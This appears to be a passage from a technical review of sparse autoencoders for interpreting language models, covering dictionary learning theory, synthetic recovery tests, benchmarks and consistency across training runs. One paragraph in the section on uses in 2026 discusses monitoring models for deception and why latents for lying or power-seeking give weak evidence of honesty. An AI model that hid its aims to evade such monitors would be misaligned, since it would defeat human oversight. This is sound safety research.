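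This affects the dictionary as well as the codes. Because the autoencoder learns A and W together, an atom can shift to a direction that the encoder can detect more easily, so A may differ from the dictionary that full inference would have produced.

Bricken and colleagues see the weaker encoder as an advantage, because iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself can't access. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is. This argument is reasonable for what one layer can extract, but weaker for deep models, where many later layers could together compute something that a single encoder pass cannot.

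### Evidence from the one-layer transformer

Of the 4,096 latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis. One of the researchers scored the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated samples from the whole range of activity, since many polysemantic neurons look consistent when only their strongest examples are inspected. Across 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

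For a few latents, a formula could replace the human judge. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because Arabic characters are easy to detect automatically, so it doesn't represent the average latent.

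They also intervened on the transformer. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation made Arabic characters less probable where they should appear. Setting the latent to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers produced text that matched the interpretation. In a broader test, a language model read each latent's description and judged which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

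I find these tests of output more persuasive than the ratings.

The autoencoder's training used only the activations and never the effect of an atom on the model's predictions, so the agreement between the two is not something the objective could have produced by itself. (A control with shuffled transformer weights gave mostly single-token latents and others that nobody could interpret.)

To measure how much the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer with x̂ in place of x. With 4,096 latents, the transformer kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, and with 131,072 it kept 94.5 per cent. They advise caution with these percentages because the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare features.

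### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network, again with an ℓ1 penalty. This time the penalty multiplied each coefficient by the length of its atom, so lengthening the atoms could not reduce it.

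| Latents | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 per cent | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35 per cent | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65 per cent | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, compared with 90 per cent for Olshausen and Field's dictionary on photographs.

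The latents were much more abstract than those of the small transformer. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Another responded to errors in computer code. Templeton and colleagues tested it on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, then on division by zero and invalid arguments. It was active in each case, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence.

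Interventions again agreed with the descriptions. Setting the code-error latent to three times its maximum made the model report an error in a correct program. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for addition during a multiplication, the model answered that 1 times 2 was 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. But these settings lie well outside the latents' normal range, so the results are better evidence of the effects a direction can have than of its role in ordinary text.

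Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well text matched the descriptions of selected latents. The match was close for text that activated a latent strongly and less close for text that activated it weakly. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a latent is active whenever its subject comes up, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about an abstract subject. They also acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents reflect the model's actual computations.

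### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The ℓ1 penalty makes most coefficients zero, but it also shrinks the others. Suppose an input contains a single atom with strength c and the atoms are perpendicular. The best coefficient s minimises (c − s)² + λs, which gives s = c − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength of every active feature. This shrinkage follows from the exponential prior, under which smaller values are always more probable.

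A TopK autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty, keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey used this rule before anyone applied it to language models. It corresponds to a prior in which every set of k atoms is equally likely and the coefficients have no preferred size. This hard form of sparsity implies that a comma and a dense technical term involve the same number of features.

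A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Its training objective usually adds the same penalty for every active latent, regardless of the latent's value. This penalty corresponds roughly to a "spike and slab" prior, in which each feature is independently absent with high probability and, when present, is equally likely to have any strength within a wide range. The number of active features can therefore differ between inputs.

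The table shows the results of applying the three rules to two inputs made of perpendicular atoms, with λ = 0.2 for ℓ1, k = 2 for TopK and a threshold of 0.2 for JumpReLU.

| Rule | Code when the strengths are 1, 0.05, 0 | Code when the strengths are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |
| TopK | 1, 0.05, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 |

If the 0.05 is noise, TopK has marked an absent feature as active on one input and dropped a real one on the other. BatchTopK, a later variant cited in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), avoids this by keeping the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

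None of these rules restores explaining away. TopK does make latents compete, but only for places among the k largest. If the weights are tied, k = 2 and the input equals a₁, then a second atom with a cosine of 0.8 to a₁ will also be active unless a third atom matches better, even though a₁ alone reconstructs the input. The priors also only approximately describe what each method assumes. They would justify the objective if the encoder always found the best code, but it doesn't.

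### From a good dictionary to the model's features

A dictionary that is sparse, rebuilds the activations and makes sense to a reader is a useful description of them. To conclude that its atoms are the model's own features, one needs three further premises:

1. Linearity and sparsity: the activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, plus small noise.
2. Identifiability: no essentially different dictionary of the same size rebuilds them as well with equally sparse codes.
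3. Optimisation: training found that dictionary, or one close to it, despite the limited encoder.

Cunningham and colleagues assume the first premise when they set up their model. They then say experiments and theory show that an ℓ1 penalty can recover the true features. This claim requires identifiability, and the uniqueness theorems support it only when the dictionary and the codes meet the theorems' conditions. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that those conditions are met.

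For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the mutual coherence is at least 0.041 however evenly the atoms are spread, so the simplest condition, the coherence bound, can guarantee unique codes for at most 12 active atoms. Real dictionaries are far less evenly spread. Bricken and colleagues found tight clusters of similar atoms, such as several for base64 (a way of writing data as text), and one such pair reduces the guarantee to a single active atom. The spark condition could allow up to 256 active atoms, but checking it is infeasible for a dictionary this large. Templeton and colleagues did not publish the number of activation dimensions, n, for Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't calculate even the coherence limit for that model.

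Readability rules out some rival dictionaries, such as one that arbitrarily mixes all the atoms and so gives dense codes that nobody could interpret, but it doesn't rule out rivals that differ in a more orderly way. In the earlier example, an ℓ1 penalty favours an atom along a₁ + a₂ ("animal" plus "elephant") over a₂, the model's own direction for "elephant". A latent with that atom is active only on elephants, so a human judge would give it the highest rating. Removing its contribution makes words about elephants less likely, and amplifying it makes them more likely. The latent therefore passes every test that Bricken and colleagues applied to the Arabic latent, even though its direction isn't the model's own. Interventions can show that a direction influences the output, but not that it is a basic unit, because a sum of two influential directions is usually influential too.

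Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller ones return coarser versions of it. They also found similar latents in a second transformer trained from a different random start, and count this as evidence that features exist beyond a single model. But they allow that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed idea, in which case there would be no definite set of features for the second premise to refer to.

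### Uses in 2026

Many applications do not require each atom to correspond to a single feature. A latent that is reliably active on faulty code can help to flag errors even if its atom is a mixture, and any direction that changes a model's behaviour predictably is useful for steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and lists editing a model's knowledge, steering it and monitoring it as the main ways such work can support safety. It presents sparse autoencoders as one of several methods for extracting features.

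Transcoders and crosscoders are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder uses a sparse hidden layer to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a single activation. Researchers can substitute transcoders for the MLP layers and trace how one latent influences another. Barez and colleagues discuss this as circuit discovery with replacement models. A crosscoder learns a single code for the activations of several layers at once. The survey also covers comparisons between models and the erasure of particular concepts.

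Barez and colleagues consider identifiability an open concern for sparse autoencoders, along with dead and duplicated latents and differences between training runs. More generally, they doubt that current methods are adequate for failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model hiding its aims. The status of the dictionary does matter when monitoring for deception. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent lies without telling any. An active latent of this kind is therefore weak evidence of deception, and an inactive one is even weaker evidence of honesty, because it counts only if the dictionary contains every direction the model might use to deceive and the encoder detects each of them.

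## Tests on synthetic activations whose features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's own features, so we cannot check directly whether a dictionary contains them. With synthetic activations, the researcher knows the true features. The researcher chooses A and s, trains an autoencoder on the resulting vectors alone, and compares its latents with the true features. Linearity and sparsity hold by construction, so if the autoencoder does not recover these features, either the data do not determine the dictionary or training did not find it.

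The simplest score is the cosine between a true feature and the closest atom. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Some researchers compute it from the cosines between atoms and others from the correlations between codes, and the two versions can disagree. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined 22 features whose best atom had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained autoencoder, and 17 in a poorly trained one, were never active when their feature was present. One cause is that the absolute cosine ignores sign. If two features have opposite directions, an atom along one of them has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, but its latent stays at zero when only the other feature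 is present.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. When the true atoms form opposite pairs or polygons, they find that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error. The codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the atoms are

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0, −1),

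and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The observation is then (0.5, 0.2), and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature has shrunk until it looks weaker than the first, and the third has vanished.

Both codes produce exactly the same observation, so no method could tell which one generated it. Any preference for sparsity would select the wrong one, so the error is not specific to the autoencoder. In the other example, the encoder does make an error. Three atoms lie 120 degrees apart, the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the observation unchanged, and the sparsest non-negative code that fits is (0.4, 0.2, 0). Iterative inference would find the 0.2 that the encoder misses.

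Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input that contains any feature almost always contains just one. They also require that no two atoms have a positive inner product. A single active feature then produces zero or negative readings on all the others, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If there are as many latents as features, the solution is unique up to order.

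The condition on the atoms is very restrictive, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can all have zero or negative inner products with one another. The theorem covers at most 200 features in 100 dimensions and excludes even the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, whose neighbouring directions have positive inner products. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a modified loss that gives less weight to dimensions in which more features overlap. They report that this loss makes latents more interpretable.

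Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that their training algorithm recovers every feature when the data come from their statistical model. A guarantee for a training algorithm is more useful than one for an ideal minimum. In controlled experiments, they noticed that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it is active about as often as that feature occurs. A latent's bias controls how often it is active, and their algorithm adjusts the biases during training. For example, if a latent's input before the ReLU has a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 2.33 makes it active on one input in 100, and a threshold of 3.09 on one in 1,000.

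Chen and colleagues also applied a variant of the algorithm to language models with up to 2 billion parameters and report that it outperformed benchmark methods. The proof doesn't extend to those results, because nobody knows whether the activations follow the generative model it assumes. But the observation about frequencies may explain some of the failures below, because features that differ greatly in frequency need latents with very different thresholds.

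### High explained variance from the wrong atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently with probability 0.00625, so each input had 20 active features on average. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, then from a larger group, and so on, so general features tend to come first.

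BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. This is surprising because TopK is designed for exactly 20 active features per input, and only about 9 per cent of these inputs have that many. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

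A rough calculation shows how the wrong atoms can explain this much variance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given input typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and accounts for 12 per cent of its squared length. If each further atom removed 12 per cent of what was left, 20 atoms would account for about 90 per cent. An encoder that selects all its atoms in a single pass will do worse than this one-at-a-time search, but training can also adapt the atoms to the data. An explained variance of 67 per cent is therefore not evidence that the true features were recovered here.

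In a more realistic version, the features' probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. All four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. These percentages count every feature equally, so they understate how much of the data the recovered features cover. The most frequent 8 per cent of features account for more than half of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. Even so, these autoencoders would be of little use to someone searching for a rare feature.

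### The number of dimensions

Compressed sensing gives a way to judge whether 100 dimensions were enough. As explained in the section on uniqueness, L1 minimisation with a known random dictionary recovers the codes once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimated the constant in simulations with 50 to 200 features. The change from failure to success came at about

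n = 2k ln(m/k).

For 3,200 features with 20 active, this is 203 dimensions, about twice the 100 that Korznikov and colleagues used. Even someone who knew the true dictionary could not expect L1 minimisation to recover the codes reliably. Without noise, the codes are still unique, because a random dictionary in 100 dimensions has a spark of 101, so each activation has only one code with 50 or fewer active atoms. Finding that code by brute force would mean searching more than 10⁵¹ possible supports.

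Wrong codes in this experiment would therefore be weak evidence against autoencoders. Wrong atoms are stronger evidence, because TopK found nearly all the right ones from the same kind of data. The threshold concerns codes, and an algorithm can learn a dictionary without being able to recover every code, as Lewicki and Sejnowski showed with three sources in two dimensions. So the constant-frequency experiment does count against the other three methods as Korznikov and colleagues trained them, but it doesn't show how those methods would behave with 300 dimensions, where the problem is much easier.

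### Replacing the encoder

An autoencoder can produce a bad code because its encoder is weak or because its atoms are wrong. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the trained atoms and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the L1 problem separately for each input. If the encoder were the problem, this should greatly improve the codes. They also ran FISTA with the true dictionary and with a dictionary learned by the classical alternating method.

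Each of their inputs had ten active features, with strengths between 0 and 1. They also tested new combinations of features. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. An encoder that detects a feature by the other features that usually occur with it will fail this test. The table gives the MCC between the true and recovered codes.

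| Atoms | How the codes were found | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, at least 0.83 on new ones |
| Alternating method, where it succeeds | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Autoencoder | its own encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

Better inference hardly helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor. Its atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. Changing the strength of FISTA's penalty by three orders of magnitude also made little difference.

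TopK was an exception when there were 100 features. Its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 using these atoms. But only about half of the atoms that TopK's own encoder selected were truly active. The encoder was the weaker part, which makes this a clear example of the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by computing a code in one pass instead of solving for it.

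The other autoencoders were hardly sparse. With 100 features, ReLU and JumpReLU latents were active about 90 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of the features were active. These autoencoders were trained with a sparsity penalty of only 0.0001. Without sparse codes, nothing rules out the invertible mixtures W that fit the data equally well, so we should expect the learned atoms to be wrong. A larger penalty might have helped, so the comparison is stronger evidence against these particular settings than against ReLU autoencoders in general.

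With 100 features in 47 dimensions, almost exactly the threshold, the alternating method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 observations to 0.98 with 1,000. Even with 100,000 observations, the autoencoders barely improved, and JumpReLU got worse.

The alternating method also fails when there are many features, with its MCC dropping to about 0.3 at 10,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call scalable dictionary learning the main open problem, but they used only 5,000 observations however many features there were. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appears only about five times. The recovery guarantee of Arora and colleagues needs roughly mk observations per round, or 100,000 here, ignoring logarithms. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method fails at scale or had too little data.

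### Codes that are far too dense

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests when an autoencoder merges features that occur together. Its experiment uses much more data per feature, with 262,144 training inputs for 256 random features, about eight of which are active at a time. The features lie in 64 dimensions, just above the threshold of about 55. In some settings, a "child" feature can be active only when its "parent" is, as with "elephant" and "animal", and in others all features are independent.

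Plascencia trained a plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty from 20 random starting points in each of ten settings. A run counted as a recovery only if every true feature had its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs met this standard, and none merged a pair of features by the study's definition. The best setting, which had twice as many latents as features, matched an average of 3.6 per cent of the features. There were no matches when the features were independent and the penalty was strongest, so the hierarchy did not cause the failure.

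The reconstructions were nearly perfect, with an error of roughly 0.1 per cent of the squared length of the input or less. However, the fraction of active latents was 10 to 28 times the fraction of active features. About 75 to 125 latents were active per input, depending on the setting. Since 64 independent atoms are enough to reproduce any vector in 64 dimensions, a perfect reconstruction with this many active latents does not show whether the atoms are right.

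Doubling the number of training updates raised the median cosine in one setting only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as practitioners do, led to the same result in all 165 settings of the full design. In theory the L1 objective should at least produce merged features, since its global optimum does so in the two-feature case. Plascencia concludes that trained autoencoders need not reach the minima that the theory describes. This is reasonable for this architecture, but the experiment did not test TopK or the other methods developed to avoid the L1 penalty's faults.

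### A larger benchmark with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is closer to the size of a small language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings cannot be active together. For example, an input cannot be both "dog" and "bird". The benchmark also has weaker correlations between features and a wide range of feature frequencies. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because an autoencoder trained on a real model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

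None of the tested architectures recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC, calculated here from the atoms, and their latents were the best detectors of individual features, but their reconstructions were poor. An autoencoder with a matching-pursuit encoder improved reconstruction without learning the true features.

Matching pursuit, familiar from K-SVD, chooses each atom to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. It fails here even though this restores some of the competition between atoms that a single pass lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failure to the encoder exploiting the overlap between features. A thorough search can find some combination of atoms that fits almost any input, as in the calculation with 3,200 random atoms, so training puts less pressure on the atoms to be correct. Bricken and colleagues had worried that stronger inference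 would find features the language model cannot use. The problem here is different, because the combinations it finds are not features.

This is consistent with FISTA's success on small problems, because FISTA can revise every coefficient at each step and penalizes activity in proportion to its size. In the matching-pursuit variant that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, a coefficient never changes once set. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.5 and are present with strengths 1 and 0.8. Matching pursuit gives the stronger atom a coefficient of 1.4, because the weaker atom partly points in the same direction, then gives the weaker one only 0.6. FISTA with a small penalty would return values close to 1 and 0.8.

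The table compares the four designs with the threshold.

| Study | Features | Dimensions | Active | 2k ln(m/k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 203 | TopK succeeds, three others fail |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, smaller problem | 100 | 47 | 10 | 46 | alternating method succeeds, TopK finds good atoms |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 | 55 | ReLU with L1 fails |
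| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 420 | partial recovery |

Autoencoders fail on both sides of the threshold, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the general explanation. Excessively dense codes explain the ReLU failures well, but they can't be the general explanation either, because BatchTopK learned the wrong atoms in the 3,200-feature test even with the right average number of active latents.

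### Random baselines on real models

When the features are unknown, a researcher can still test whether a trained autoencoder does better than one that could not have learned them. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open language models. The first fixes its atoms at random directions and learns only the encoder. The second keeps a random encoder and learns the atoms and the thresholds. The third, which they call soft-frozen, lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

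They used three main tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test works much like that of Cunningham and colleagues, but its score is the share of texts for which a language model correctly predicts whether the latent is active. The probing test selects the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent classifies texts. The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

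These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which somewhat overstates the result, because their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across both models and all the variants, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

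The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because its atoms can still turn partway toward features. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to turn far enough to match a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but partial alignment may be enough to pass these tests. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the highest possible cosine with an initially perpendicular feature to 0.31. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681, so partial alignment can't easily account for the whole result.

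The more likely explanation is that the tests are easy to pass. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, and the probing test selects the best one. The test is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it repeatedly on one fixed Gemma autoencoder and estimated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The scores for trained and random atoms in the table differ by 0.029, so training may give no advantage, or it may give one that the test cannot detect.

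### From synthetic data to language models

A good reconstruction is weak evidence for a dictionary if a wrong dictionary could easily have achieved it. Plascencia's autoencoders could reproduce almost anything, so their near-perfect scores are no evidence that they found the true features. On Gemma, random atoms with the same covariance as the activations explained 57 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after full training. Training therefore captured structure beyond the covariance, but that structure may not be the model's features, because the wrong dictionaries in the synthetic tests had also adapted to their data.

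Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an architecture is very unlikely to work on language models if it fails on data that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. This argument holds only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data had half the dimensions that the threshold requires. If the true number of features equals the number of latents in their Gemma autoencoder, and 160 are active, the threshold is about 1,960 dimensions and the model has 2,304. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold is about 2,150 and the model has 4,096. Nobody knows the true numbers, but on this measure their synthetic test may well be harder than the real task.

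In other respects synthetic data are too easy. Three of the four designs mostly use independent features or simple pairs, and none includes features that the model represents nonlinearly. A success such as TopK's 99.9 per cent is therefore less likely to carry over to real activations than it might seem. Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained version on Gemma, and took this to mean that its synthetic success was an artefact of the simple setting. But they had also argued that the tests used on Gemma can't distinguish good features from random ones, so those tests can't show that TopK's features on Gemma are bad.

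According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on both synthetic and language-model benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit autoencoders do poorly on both despite good reconstruction. Rankings of architectures are less dependable than these patterns. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Matryoshka had come first in the benchmark's own tests, but those did not include TopK. The two groups used different recovery scores, and their training settings may also have differed.

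Chanin checked several of the benchmarks for real models on synthetic autoencoders of known quality. One, which measures how well removing latents eliminates a spurious association, was negatively correlated with true quality when it removed many latents. On another, real autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained. A version of probing with 113 data sets was the most reliable. This method can't check interpretability ratings or the editing test, because synthetic vectors have no text to describe and no model to edit.

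In direct comparisons, the methods differ much less on real models than on synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes of Gemma-2-2B activations for eight text data sets. The alternating method with FISTA averaged 95.8 per cent, a TopK autoencoder 94.6 per cent, and a classifier that used the raw activations 95.6 per cent. That order agrees with their synthetic results, but all three scores are high because a classifier can combine many imperfect latents. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so the failure on new combinations has not been tested on language models.

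## Repeated training runs: do the same features come back?

The true dictionary for a language model's activations is unknown, so researchers can't check a learned dictionary against it, but they can train the autoencoder twice and compare the results. The two runs use the same activations and settings and differ only in the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. If the data determine the dictionary and training finds it, both runs should return the same atoms, though possibly in a different order. If the runs disagree, at least one of those conditions has failed. Agreement is weaker evidence that both hold, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

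### Matching two dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure agreement with the pairwise MCC. This is the MCC of the synthetic tests applied to the atoms of two learned dictionaries, using absolute cosines and the best one-to-one pairing, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. Suppose each run has learned three atoms, with these cosines between them:

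| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The closest atom to a₁ is b₁, but pairing them leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.87. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives the highest possible total, 0.94 + 0.91 + 0.40 = 2.25, so the MCC is 2.25/3 = 0.75.

Other researchers count the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the runs share two features out of three. If the last pair's cosine rose from 0.40 to 0.69, the MCC would rise to 0.85 but the shared fraction would stay the same.

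The number of dimensions also affects how similar two directions are likely to be by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In eight dimensions, by a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would have an MCC of about 0.6.

### Two results that seem to conflict

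In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They matched latents between runs separately by encoder rows and by decoder atoms, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two runs with 32,768 latents each shared 42 per cent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, runs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

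They then compared nine runs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Latents that don't return in another run can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell when the latent was active with 86.5 per cent accuracy. Yet its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. The first run alone gave no reason to doubt it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a learned dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be read as a complete list of the features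 a model uses.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, and gave the autoencoder the correct number of features (m) and active features (k). A TopK autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true dictionary, and agreement between runs converged to a similar value. A ReLU autoencoder reached only 0.63 with the true dictionary, which is close to chance in eight dimensions. On the residual stream of Pythia-160M, TopK runs with 16,384 latents had a pairwise MCC of about 0.80.

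An MCC of 0.80 doesn't mean that the runs share 80 per cent of their features, but the difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. In the Pythia comparison by Paulo and Belrose, the average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was still below 0.80. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest MCC, so 0.80 is nearer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. Their dictionary was half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as m or k increases. Training time doesn't help explain the gap, because overlap grows with longer training and Paulo and Belrose's runs, which agreed less, had seen 16 times as many tokens.

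### Width, frequency and the sparsity rule

As dictionaries grow, the number of shared features can rise even if the percentage falls. Forty-two per cent of 32,768 latents is about 14,000, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000, although these figures come from different language models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries should recover the same common features as smaller ones and then add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders of increasing size on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Their theorem assumes that a fixed set of features exists and that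 the learner uses a suitable k, so it can't establish either. But the persistence of so many features is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary.

Frequency has a similar effect between seeds. In the Pythia runs of Song and colleagues, matched latents that were active about once in a million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. This may be because different runs can learn different true features when there are too few latents to cover them all. In their synthetic data, where 80 latents had to cover 800 equally common features, the MCC was 0.75 with the true dictionary but only 0.60 between runs. A latent that doesn't reappear in another run may therefore still be correct.

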